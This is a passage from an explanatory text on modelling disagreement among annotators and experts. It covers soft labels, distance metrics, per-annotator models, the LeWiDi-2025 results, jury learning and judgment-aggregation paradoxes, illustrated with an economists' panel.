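
Most of this evidence comes from members of the public judging sentences and photographs, but experts disagree too. According to *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists all gave the same diagnosis in only 424 of 792 suspected melanoma cases.

The test closest to policy advice uses judges' votes. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) collected votes from about 11,000 cases at the European Court of Human Rights, where seven judges usually decide by majority whether a state has violated an article of the human rights convention. They trained a legal language model to predict the outcomes from the facts of each case, using either the court's decision or the judges' vote shares as the label.

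Soft labels barely improved the match between the model's probabilities and the judges' votes. The average distance between them fell from 26.2 to 25.8, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (the worst possible). The F1 score, which combines how many violations the model finds with how often its findings are right, dropped from 68.0 to 65.2. On split votes alone, it dropped from 53.7 to 46.2, but the test set had only 112 such votes, so the scores varied a lot between runs.

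One likely reason is that the soft labels added little information. Only about 7 percent of the votes were split, and the soft and hard labels are identical when a vote is unanimous. A single judge dissented in around 60 percent of the split votes by seven-judge chambers. The facts of a case may also be little help in predicting what will divide the judges. Xu and colleagues found more disagreement when the applicant belonged to a vulnerable group, a category that the court has never defined. A developer who trains on economists' votes should have more disagreement to learn from, but could have the same problem if the text of a proposal does not show why it is controversial.

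Dermatologists disagree more often, and their answers contain more information. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) uses photographs of skin conditions, each with ranked lists of possible diagnoses from several dermatologists. Earlier researchers had turned such lists into soft labels by giving a doctor's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, then adding the weights for each diagnosis and rescaling them to sum to 1. If one doctor writes "hemangioma, then melanoma" and another writes only "melanoma", the weights are 1 and 1.5, so the soft label is 0.4 for hemangioma, a benign growth, and 0.6 for melanoma. Unlike a vote count, this label reflects some of each expert's doubt.

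Stutz and colleagues object to treating such a label as exact. Lists from a few doctors are compatible with many underlying distributions, so the researchers generated 1,000 plausible ones for each case and checked how often the leading diagnosis changed. How much the distributions vary depends on how reliable the doctors are, which nobody knows, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions. When they assumed moderate reliability, the leading diagnosis was seriously uncertain in at least a quarter of cases. An AI system's measured accuracy could differ by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable sets of distributions, which is enough to change which system looks best.

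They also distinguish two reasons why a label may be uncertain. Annotation uncertainty comes from having too few or unreliable annotators, so adding doctors or training them better can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty comes from the case itself. If a photograph does not show enough to identify the condition, for example, more opinions about it will not help. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* provides an example of inherent uncertainty. It measured dermatologists' agreement on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They scored 0.08 on images that AI systems repeatedly misclassified and 0.61 on other images.

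### Measuring the match

Plank observed in 2022 that most papers on learning from disagreement still tested their models against hard labels. This hides the benefit of soft-label training and can even make it look worse than hard-label training. Suppose annotators split 62, 25 and 13 percent, and a model predicts exactly those shares. Standard calibration tests count the majority answer as correct, so they penalise the model for being only 62 percent confident in it. In Kohli's experiment, the hard-label model had a calibration error of 0.036 by this test and the soft-label model 0.098, although the soft-label model's predictions were much closer to people's answers. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) warns of the same bias in medicine, where tests against single labels favour models that imitate those labels over models that express realistic doubt.

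Cross-entropy against the soft label avoids this problem but is hard to interpret, because a perfect prediction scores 1.03 for the forty economists and 0 for a unanimous panel. KL divergence is 0 for a perfect prediction in both cases, but both measures heavily penalize near-zero probabilities for answers that some experts gave. If 39 of 40 economists agree and a model gives the lone dissenter's answer a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence is 0.23. That is over seven times the penalty for predicting (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) on the minimum wage, which underestimates the share of dissenters by ten percentage points.

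*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted the distribution of people's answers about irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and inference. In a separate task, teams predicted individual annotators' answers. Earlier rounds used cross-entropy to score the predicted distributions, but the organizers dropped it after Rizzi and colleagues showed that it behaves counterintuitively and that simpler distance measures work better for two-way choices.

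For unordered answers they adopted the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. For the economists, this distance is 0.8 for the prediction (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and 0.2 for (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The model that ignored the lone dissenter gets 0.05, the smallest error of the three on this measure. Kurniawan and colleagues propose a related metric called soft accuracy, the part of the distribution that the model got right, which is 0.6 for the first prediction and 0.9 for the second. Of the metrics they compared, soft accuracy agreed best with people's preferences, but the agreement was modest.

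Manhattan distance ignores the order of the answers. Predicting (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for the economists scores 0.2, and so does (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), even though the first moves a tenth of the panel from "agree" to "uncertain" and the second moves it to "disagree". The organizers therefore used the Wasserstein distance for rating scales. It multiplies each misplaced share by the number of steps it would have to move, which gives 0.1 for the first prediction and 0.2 for the second.

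On the paraphrase task, where people gave ratings from −5 to 5, the lowest average Wasserstein distance was 0.98, compared with 3.23 for a baseline that always predicted the most frequent distribution in the training data. The best irony system improved proportionally less on this baseline, with a Manhattan distance of 0.42 against 0.52. For economists, the Wasserstein distance makes sense only if "uncertain" lies halfway between the other two answers. That fits an economist who sees the evidence as evenly balanced, but not one who, like Autor on foreign aid, did not understand the question.

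No single distance is enough to evaluate a model. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a model can score well on contested yes-or-no items by predicting about 0.5 for everything. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem with the judges' votes. They applied temperature scaling, which adjusts the confidence of all a model's predictions by the same factor, and in this case it made them much less confident. The distance from the judges fell from 41.0 to 28.3 on split votes but rose from 25.1 to 37.2 on unanimous ones. Reporting the entropy correlation next to a distance would expose a model that hedges on everything.

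### What the shares leave unexplained

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict how a group answered. Critics of soft labels object that the shares mix ambiguity, conflicting values and mistakes. Of the twelve economists who oppose the minimum-wage rise, two may have misread the proposal, four may expect large job losses and six may object to the government setting wages at all. The soft label combines all twelve answers into a single value, 0.3, so a model trained on it learns to reproduce the two misreadings along with the ten considered objections.

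The distribution of answers doesn't show which disagreements are legitimate. Singh and colleagues can reply that their claim covers only legitimate disagreement, but then their argument works only after someone has removed the mistakes. Asking more people doesn't remove them. If 5 percent of economists misread a badly worded proposal, surveying a thousand of them would give a precise estimate of a distribution that still includes those misreadings. Stutz and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their method has difficulty distinguishing ambiguous cases from unreliable annotation.

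On factual questions, the share of experts who give an answer is also a poor guide to how likely it is to be right. Suppose twenty economists say a particular law reduced employment, twelve say it didn't and eight are unsure. If each of the 32 who took a side had a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "yes" would be 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1. Economists' errors are far from independent, so the real odds are much lower, but there is no reason for them to match the 20 to 12 split. A soft label is the correct target for a model asked how economists divide on the question, but an official who wants to know whether the law reduced employment needs a different calculation.

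The mixture also makes a model hard to update. If a strong new study shows few job losses, only the four economists who expected large losses have a reason to change their answer. A model that has learned only the 0.3 has no basis for calculating how far that share should fall.

Soft labels also do not show how answers to different questions are related. Suppose the panel splits twenty to twenty on raising the minimum wage and again on raising the top rate of income tax. The same twenty economists might support both proposals, or ten might support both, ten only the first, ten only the second and ten neither. The soft labels are the same in both cases. In the first case, an official who sides with the supporters of a higher minimum wage can infer that they also support the higher tax rate. In the second, those supporters are evenly split on tax, so the official cannot infer what they would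 recommend. A model can learn this difference only if its training data show which answers came from the same person.

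## Modelling each annotator separately

If a dataset records who gave each answer, a model can learn which views go together, such as whether supporters of a higher minimum wage also tend to support a higher top rate of income tax. Merging the answers to each question into a soft label removes this information.

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out another problem with merging answers when different people answer different questions. Suppose 24 of the forty economists favour higher minimum wages. Ten of the forty judge one proposal, and seven of them happen to be in favour. Another ten judge a nearly identical proposal, and only four are in favour. The majority labels are now "support" and "oppose", though nobody has changed their mind. A model given the identity of each annotator can attribute the difference to the choice of people, while a model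 given only the labels has to attribute it to the wording.

Researchers who want datasets and models to preserve annotators' differing answers call their view perspectivism. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, draws on a 2015 paper by Aroyo and Welty that listed seven "myths" about annotation, including the beliefs that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. Basile had also argued that developers should account for disagreement when testing a model as well as when training it.

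Cabitza and his co-authors distinguish weak perspectivism, which gathers many opinions but may still reduce them to one label, from strong perspectivism, which keeps them all through training or testing. They apply the idea beyond matters of taste. In a radiology study they cite, 13 experts diagnosed 427 images. None agreed with the majority on more than 89 percent of the images, so a model that reproduced the majority answers perfectly would have disagreed with every expert on at least 11 percent.

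### Heads, embeddings and prompts

The most direct design gives every annotator a separate output. In the version that Davani and colleagues tested, a language model called BERT turns a text x into a list of 768 numbers, h(x). All the annotators share this part, the encoder. Each annotator j then has an output layer, or head, with its own weights Wⱼ and constants bⱼ:

pⱼ(y | x) = softmax(Wⱼ h(x) + bⱼ)

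The softmax function turns the scores for the possible answers into probabilities that add up to one. Training on an answer from annotator j updates that annotator's head and the shared encoder, but no other head. Missing answers add nothing to the loss, so the annotators don't all have to judge the same items.

Davani and colleagues tried this on 27,665 social-media posts labelled for hate speech by 18 people, with about three labels per post. The heads predicted individual answers with an F1 score of 63.2, compared with 60.9 for 18 separate models, which took seven times as long to train. The heads' majority vote also matched the annotators' majority better than a model trained on majority labels did, at 59.5 against 57.3.

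Training a head takes many answers from its annotator. With two possible answers, each head has 1,538 numbers to learn, and the 18 annotators gave about 4,800 answers each. In a second dataset, on emotions in Reddit posts, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 answers in the training set, and some had no examples of an emotion their head had to detect. There the heads did worse than majority-label training on four of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 answers, the heads did better than majority-label training on four of six, though the scores still overlapped heavily between runs.

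The personal part of the model can be much smaller than a full head. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) tested a version that gives each person only one number, a bias, for each possible answer and adds it to a score that everyone shares. If the shared scores give probabilities of (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) for "agree", "uncertain" and "disagree", adding 1 to one economist's score for "disagree" changes that person's prediction to (0.33, 0.13, 0.54). On tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral content, the F1 score for individual answers was 62.6 with no personal component, 66.8 with biases and 72.8 with full heads. The annotators had labelled about 5,000 tweets each on average, which suits full heads.

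A constant bias would describe most economists badly. An economist who expects large job losses should lean towards "disagree" on "The government should raise the minimum wage" but towards "agree" on "A higher minimum wage would reduce employment", so the personal component has to depend on the question.

Annotator embeddings allow this with few numbers per person. An embedding eⱼ represents the person as h(x) represents the text, and one network combines the two for everybody. Xu and Jurgens give the general form:

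p(y | x, j) = softmax(φ(h(x), eⱼ))

Here φ is a function that the network learns from all the annotators' answers. In *You Are What You Annotate* (2023), φ involves a weighted sum of the text's numbers and the person's. A simpler version for yes-or-no questions multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Suppose training gives one economist the embedding (1, 1) and another (1, −1), and places the minimum-wage proposal at (1, −2) and the tax proposal at (1, 0). On the minimum wage, the first economist's score is 1 − 2 = −1, which means a 27 percent chance of support, and the second's is 1 + 2 = 3, which means 95 percent. On tax, both score 1, which means 73 percent. The first number in each list might reflect concern about inequality and the second expected job losses, but training does not label them.

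Once a model has learned its embedding dimensions from other people's answers, a modest number of answers can be enough to estimate a new person's embedding. Xu and Jurgens therefore consider embeddings better suited than heads to datasets with thousands of annotators who each gave few answers.

The third design has no numbers for the person at all. The developer puts some of the person's past answers into a language model's prompt, adds the new question, and reads off the probability of each possible answer:

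pⱼ(y | x) = P(y | Eⱼ, x) / Σ P(y′ | Eⱼ, x)

Eⱼ stands for the past questions and answers, P is the language model's probability for the text of an answer, and the sum runs over all valid answers. The method works with even a single past answer, and adding someone to the panel requires no retraining. However, the prompt can hold only so many past answers, and the language model may not pick up the pattern in them.

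### Partial pooling

An economist who has voted on four tax proposals and supported all of them probably doesn't support every tax proposal. A model that treats people as unrelated would still predict support with certainty. A model that treats everyone alike would predict the panel's average, perhaps 50 percent, and ignore the four votes. Partial pooling gives an estimate in between:

(n × own rate + m × group rate) / (n + m)

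where n is the number of answers from the person and m controls how strongly the estimate leans on the group. With m = 8, the economist's four votes give (4 + 4) / 12, or 67 percent. Forty votes in favour out of forty would give 92 percent. The data can also determine m, since a large value fits best when the members of a group differ little.

Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful models of annotators use some form of partial pooling. Annotators' heads share an encoder, and embeddings put everyone in a common space, so one person's answers help to interpret another's. An older method by Cohn and Specia learns how closely each pair of annotators' answers correlate. If two economists have usually agreed on trade, one's vote helps to predict the other's. Ren and colleagues use penalties that keep the average bias close to zero and discourage large individual biases, so the estimate for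 a person with few answers stays near the average.

Pooling distorts the estimates for dissenters. The same formula gives an estimated support of 33 percent for an economist who opposes every tax rise and has voted against four. Pulling the estimate towards 50 percent does not make it less accurate for an economist who really does support half of all tax rises.

### Thirty-one eye doctors

Researchers can model annotators individually without adopting perspectivism. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) did so to get a better single diagnosis from photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors grade these photographs in five steps for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Different doctors agreed on the grade only 55 percent of the time, and a doctor who graded the same photograph again gave the same grade 71 percent of the time.

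The researchers trained a network with a shared encoder and one head for each of 31 doctors, then froze it and learned a weight for each head. For every photograph, they combined the predictions from the heads of doctors who had not graded it, and adjusted the weights to bring the result closer to the average opinion of those who had. A head whose mistakes differed from the others' tended to get a larger weight, because combining different mistakes helps to cancel them.

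Guan and colleagues tested their networks against grades that three retina specialists had agreed on after discussion. A network trained on the average of the doctors' opinions was wrong on 23.8 percent of photographs. The network with one weight per doctor did better than every other version they tried, including one whose weights varied with the photograph.

The weights came from predicting colleagues' opinions, not from the specialists' grades. On policy questions, they would therefore have the same weakness as Dawid and Skene's method, which gives more weight to economists who vote with the majority.

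The doctors' inconsistency also limits how well any model can imitate them. If a doctor wavers between two grades and repeats the earlier one 71 percent of the time, the doctor gives the more common grade about 82 percent of the time, assuming that the two readings are independent. Even a perfect model of that doctor would therefore fail to predict the doctor's grade on nearly one photograph in five.

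### The 2025 competition

The LeWiDi-2025 competition tested several of these designs on the same data in a task that involved predicting individual annotators' answers. Leonardelli and colleagues scored the irony and inference datasets by the share of wrong answers, treating each of the three inference labels as a separate yes-or-no choice. For sarcasm and paraphrase ratings, they divided the average distance between predicted and actual ratings by the length of the scale. Zero is always a perfect score. The table compares the three leading systems with a baseline that always predicts the dataset's most frequent answer.

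| Dataset | Annotators | Training answers per person | Most frequent answer | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | about 120 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 |
| Sarcasm, 1 to 6 | 872 | about 29 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 |
| Paraphrase, −5 to 5 | 4 | 400 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 |
| Inference, three labels | 4 | about 360 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 |
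| Overall place | | | 5th | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

The baseline finished ahead of five of the nine teams. Three of those five had skipped at least one dataset and received the random-guessing score for it, so the baseline's rank somewhat overstates its performance. But on irony, only the winner clearly beat the baseline, and by less than three percentage points.

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the winning system. They trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on more than forty datasets, many with varying human answers, and then on the competition's own data. Each example in this last stage contained a series of answers from one person, which trained the model to infer that person's habits. At test time the prompt contained an average of 16 to 35 past answers, depending on the dataset. For ratings, they submitted the median of the predicted distribution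 because it has the smallest expected distance from the actual rating.

They also tested the system with parts removed. With only one past answer in the prompt, the error rate rose from 0.156 to 0.185 on sarcasm and from 0.119 to 0.216 on paraphrases. Removing the annotators' demographic details made no significant difference on three datasets and raised the irony error rate only from 0.289 to 0.295. Without the extra training, the model's error rate on irony was 0.336, worse than always giving the most frequent answer.

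The runner-up used OpenAI's GPT-4o with no extra training and put ten of the annotator's past answers in each prompt. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, compared two ways of choosing the ten: items similar to the new one, or a sample that preserved the person's usual mix of answers. The choice made little difference to the individual predictions. The models picked up some personal habits. One annotator rating paraphrases gave a 0 far more often than the others, and the models reproduced this pattern and never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it. But the models often predicted unanimity on simple-looking items that had divided the annotators.

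The two datasets with four annotators are the closest to an expert panel. Ignatev and colleagues describe the paraphrase annotators as experts, and annotators on both datasets gave a short written reason for every answer. All three leading systems used these reasons. twinhter, which fine-tuned a much smaller model on pairs of texts and annotators, won by a wide margin on these datasets. The exact margins are uncertain because the test sets had only 50 items each, but these annotators, with hundreds of explained answers each, were evidently easier to model than the hundreds of people who each gave a few dozen answers without explanations.

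The three leading teams also took the top three places in the task of predicting the whole distribution, by averaging their predictions for individual annotators. A developer who models each economist can therefore still report how the economists split, or choose whose predicted votes to combine into a panel.

### People the models predict badly

Every annotator in the competition's test data had also appeared in its training data. In *PERSEVAL*, Lo, Casola and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unrealistic, because a working system usually serves people who did not help to train it. They propose testing on new people, with the model given either some of each person's traits or a few of their answers.

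Knowing an annotator's demographic traits helps only a little in predicting their ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3, an open-weight language model, on 147,297 ratings of qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and sentiment by 2,614 people. Adding a person's age, gender, race and education to the text improved predictions of that person's ratings of new texts. Adding an arbitrary identification number for each person improved predictions much more, and including the traits as well brought almost no further gain. Neither the traits nor the numbers helped with people the model had not seen in training.

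The traits seem to have helped by identifying individual annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from annotators whose combination of traits was unique. If a dataset includes only one woman in her seventies with a doctorate, a model can learn her labelling habits from that description without learning anything about older women or people with doctorates. The same could easily happen with a panel of forty economists, where a university, a specialism and an age group may be enough to identify someone.

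Models also predict people less accurately when those people disagree with others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and measured how often each annotator's answers differed from other people's answers to the same texts. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure went with a rise of 0.025 in mean squared error, with the rating range scaled to a width of 1. On a 100-point scale, a typical error of 20 points would grow to about 25.

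Some of those annotators may have been careless, since careless people also disagree with others a lot, and their answers are hard to predict for a different reason. But partial pooling would produce the same pattern among careful people with unusual views.

More surprisingly, Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant link between how many texts a person had rated and how well the algorithms predicted that person's ratings. This does not show that five answers are enough, because the study compared people who happened to have rated different numbers of texts and did not test the effect of removing anyone's answers. It also did not include language models prompted with past answers.

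Disagreement that comes from difficulty causes another problem. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which 164 crowd workers named the unstated link between two passages, such as cause or contrast. With five broad categories, a model with annotator embeddings got 84 percent of individual answers right, and a soft-label model, which predicts the same answer for everyone, got 46 percent. With 17 finer categories, these figures fell to 44 and 29 percent. A model with annotator heads got 34 percent right with five categories and 10 percent with 17.

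With five categories, the embedding model also estimated the whole distribution better than the soft-label model, with a Manhattan distance of 0.37 against 0.55. With 17 categories, the soft-label model did better, at 0.88 against 1.19. The finer categories hurt predictions most for workers who rarely matched the majority. The embedding model predicted 25 percent of their answers correctly, compared with 44 percent for workers who usually agreed with the majority.

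Yung and colleagues examined some of the failures by hand and found workers who chose "no relation" when a pair of passages was too hard to interpret. The model had trouble predicting when they would give this answer because it reflected confusion rather than a stable view about the passages. An economist who answers "uncertain" whenever a question is confusing or outside their field would be hard to predict for the same reason.

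### Few experts, few answers

A panel that votes once a week produces about 520 answers per member in ten years, if nobody misses a vote. This is more than the paraphrase annotators supplied, but they repeated the same task, while policy questions range from tariffs to drug laws. Spread evenly over twenty topics, 520 questions leave 26 per topic, about as many as Sorensen and Choi put in a prompt. A BERT-sized head with three possible answers would have to learn 2,307 parameters from all 520 answers. For most expert panels, prompts or small embeddings with strong partial pooling therefore make more sense. The developer should also keep the experts' comments, since all three leading systems in the competition used written reasons where they were available.

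For an economist who has just joined, a short questionnaire would probably be more useful than a CV. Orlikowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which task-related attitudes mattered more than demographics, and Fuchs and colleagues found that economists' policy positions were closely related to their values. Neither study shows that such answers would predict a particular economist's votes, so the developer would have to test this on economists whose votes were left out of training.

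Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has learned individual views. On a question that splits a panel 36 to 4, predicting "agree" for everyone is right 90 percent of the time and wrong about every dissenter. A developer should compare the model with that rule and with one that always predicts each person's most common answer, and should report errors on dissenting votes separately. For a school of thought with only a few members, even ten years of voting may contain too few dissents for a reliable check.

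## Letting a chosen jury decide

A developer who can predict how each economist would vote still has to decide whose votes count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that every classifier already reflects such a decision. A model trained on majority labels favors the views of whichever group supplied the most annotators, and usually nobody chose that group. They propose that developers choose openly by specifying a jury with a stated number of seats for each kind of member.

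The usual post-training of chatbots also favours some views over others. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that under ideal conditions the reward model ranks answers by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. With three answers, each annotator in effect gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. If developers first keep only the majority's choice for each pair, the ranking follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins.

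Suppose 100 annotators rank three chatbot answers about raising the minimum wage. One answer recommends the rise, one explains both sides, and one opposes the rise. Fifty-five annotators rank them in that order. The other 45 put the explanation first, the opposing answer second and the recommendation last. Under the Borda count, the explanation wins by 145 points to the recommendation's 110. Under the Copeland rule, the recommendation wins because it beats each alternative by 55 to 45. The choice of rule, a routine step in preparing the data, therefore decides whether the chatbot takes a position.

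### From seats to a verdict

Jury learning works as follows:

1. The developer specifies the seats, such as six for public-finance economists and six for trade economists.
2. A program fills them with randomly drawn annotators who match the description.
3. A model predicts each juror's answer to the new question.
4. The program averages the jurors' predicted answers.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 with new jurors, 100 times in the published tests, and takes the median of the averages as the verdict.

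The median limits the effect of a few badly predicted jurors, but not of errors the model makes about most of them. The spread of the averages measures how much the verdict depends on which jurors are drawn.

Gordon and colleagues trained their model on 107,620 social-media comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4. The model combines an embedding of the comment with embeddings of the person rating it and of the groups that person belongs to. On new comments, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. A version that used only people's groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling individuals.

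The standard model was also much less accurate for some groups than for others. Its error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, while the jury model's errors were 0.62 and 0.65. Averaging across raters cancelled some of the remaining error. When ten people rated a comment, the jury model's prediction of their average rating was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard model.

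### What the moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose twelve-person juries for an imaginary platform, choosing members by race, gender and political affiliation. The 16 juries they could analyse had, on average, 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. The standard model predicted the chosen jurors' ratings poorly, with an error of 1.05, compared with 0.62 for the jury model.

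The juries reversed 13.6 percent of the standard model's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed about these comments 46 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the other comments.

Some of the reversals may not be due to the moderators' choice of jury, because the comparison changed the model as well as the jury. The two models made different predictions even for the same ten raters. Running the jury model with the dataset's own mix of people would have isolated the effect of the moderators' choices. The reversals show that the choice of people and model can matter, but not that the new decisions were better.

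The method was less reliable in a later test. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other models on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on the toxicity dataset, which Gordon and colleagues had also used. This is possibly because the training and test sets shared only 40 percent of their annotators on that dataset, compared with at least 85 percent on the others. The same difficulty would arise with an economist who has just joined a panel and has few or no answers in the training data.

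### Moving seats between economists

Suppose that 24 of the forty economists judging the minimum-wage proposal specialize in public finance and 16 in trade. The public-finance economists split 16 agree, 4 uncertain and 4 disagree, and the trade economists split 4, 4 and 8. If the model predicts every vote correctly, the expected shares depend only on the seats:

| Composition | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
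|---|---|---|---|
| All forty economists | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Half the seats for each field | 46% | 21% | 33% |
| Three-quarters for trade economists | 35% | 23% | 42% |

When the trade economists hold three-quarters of the seats, the "agree" share is ¾ × 4/16 from them plus ¼ × 16/24 from the public-finance economists, or 35 percent. The leading answer changes from "agree" to "disagree", although no economist has changed their mind.

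Individual juries vary around these shares. Among twelve-person juries with six members from each field, about 20 percent would have more opponents than supporters. With nine trade economists and three public-finance economists, 54 percent would. The median verdict is "agree" in the first case and, by a small margin, "disagree" in the second. An adviser should report how often the sampled juries differ, as well as the median.

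Gordon and colleagues also describe counterfactual juries, which show the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict. If pₖ is the current number of seats for group k and p*ₖ the new number, the program minimizes

Σ (pₖ − p*ₖ)²

while keeping the total at twelve and requiring the jury's average to cross the threshold for the opposite verdict. Count "agree" as 1, "uncertain" as 0 and "disagree" as −1. The public-finance economists then average 0.5 and the trade economists −0.25, so a jury with six of each averages 0.125. Moving two seats to trade economists brings the average to exactly zero, and moving a third makes it negative. The counterfactual jury therefore has nine trade economists and three public-finance economists.

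An official can see from this that the recommendation holds unless trade economists get more than two-thirds of the seats. Few people would give them that many on a question about minimum wages, so most reasonable ways of dividing the seats between these two fields lead to the same recommendation. Labour economists would have a stronger claim to seats than either group, but rearranging this panel can't show how they would vote.

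### Who controls the jury, and who is on it

A dishonest developer could also use a counterfactual search to find which seats to change. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could exclude a relevant group on purpose, but reply that similar choices are hidden in current methods. They want developers to publish the jury's composition, let affected people challenge it, and offer a public version in which anyone can try other juries.

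A developer could still try fifty jury compositions and publish the most convenient one. Fixing the seats before looking at any predicted votes would make this harder. The rule for allocating seats could vary by topic. In one of Gordon and colleagues' scenarios, a news site reserves four of its twelve seats for people from the group that a story concerns. A policy adviser could reserve seats for specialists in the subject, although someone would have to decide who qualifies. Gordon and colleagues also insist that an organization remains responsible for its classifier's decisions and shouldn't be able to blame the jury.

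Assigning seats by group also treats a group's members as interchangeable. A seat for "a trade economist" can go to any of the four who agree or the eight who disagree. Xu and Jurgens warn annotation researchers against the ecological fallacy, which is inferring an individual's view from a group's average. Gordon and colleagues reply that their system predicts individuals and shows where each juror stands within the group. That improves the predictions but doesn't make the group a sensible basis for allocating seats.

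On a jury of economists, assigning seats by how many job losses each economist expects would separate the camps more clearly than assigning them by field. But the more closely the seat descriptions match the question, the more directly the developer chooses the answer. Describing seats by training or research experience leaves more for the jury to decide.

Predicted jurors can't deliberate either, so none of them can point out something that the others have overlooked. Gordon and colleagues accept this limit and say they borrowed only selection and voting from real juries. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), which uses language models as jurors in criminal cases, also leaves out the group discussion.

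Predicted jurors also haven't agreed to serve. Gordon and colleagues treat this mainly as a privacy issue, and suggest warning annotators that others might be able to recover their personal details. On a small expert panel, the model could also attribute a vote to a recognizable economist on a bill that the economist has never read. Developers should ask panel members for permission to predict their votes and let them correct the predictions. When a decision is important enough, developers could also convene the real panel, which would add the deliberation that a predicted jury lacks.

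### When majority votes contradict each other

Social choice theory studies how groups combine their members' preferences or judgments. One of its central results is that majority votes on linked questions can be inconsistent. For example, most of a group of forty economists could accept each of two premises about minimum wages, while most reject the conclusion that follows from them, that the minimum wage should rise. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this problem the discursive dilemma.

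Their starkest example involves three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will accept the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, yet all three workers reject the sacrifice.

A jury-based adviser that answered each question separately would contradict itself in the same way. Better predictions wouldn't help, because every worker's own views are consistent. List and Pettit prove that no rule, including majority voting, can always produce complete and consistent collective judgments if it accepts every consistent set of individual views and treats all people alike and all propositions alike.

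Three jurors are enough to see why:

| | Few jobs would be lost | A rise that costs few jobs is worth having | These two statements are not both true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | yes | yes | no |
| Juror B | yes | no | yes |
| Juror C | no | yes | yes |

Each statement has two supporters, so a rule based only on the number of supporters has to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory, and so is rejecting all three, because rejecting the last one means the other two are both true.

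Giving some jurors more weight doesn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a stronger theorem by Dietrich and List. It covers rules that decide each proposition only from the votes on it and respect unanimous votes. For a rich enough set of linked propositions, the only such rule that is always complete and consistent is to copy the same person's judgments every time.

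A group therefore has to give something up. It can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, but List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about which propositions are the premises. An economist who is sure the rise is a mistake may reject a premise for that reason.

Another option is to adopt a proposition only if more than (k − 1)/k of the group supports it, where k is the number of propositions, counting a proposition and its denial as one. With three propositions and twelve jurors, at least nine have to agree. This prevents contradictions but leaves many questions undecided. List and Pettit think most groups could get little done this way, but an adviser can report that the jury reached no collective view.

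Ordinary majority voting is also safe when an odd number of jurors can be lined up in a single order so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The majority's views are then those of the juror in the middle. Economists who differed only in how much they favoured redistribution might fit this pattern. They are less likely to fit it if they also disagree about employment effects, since someone who strongly favours redistribution might expect either large or small job losses.

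### Juries for written advice

Later researchers have adapted juries to systems that write answers instead of choosing labels. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, suggest predicting how much each juror would value a response and combining the values uᵢ with a welfare function:

w = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of jurors and α sets how much inequality between them matters. At α = 0 the result is the average, and as α grows it approaches the value for the least satisfied juror. At α = 1 the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the values, replaces the formula.

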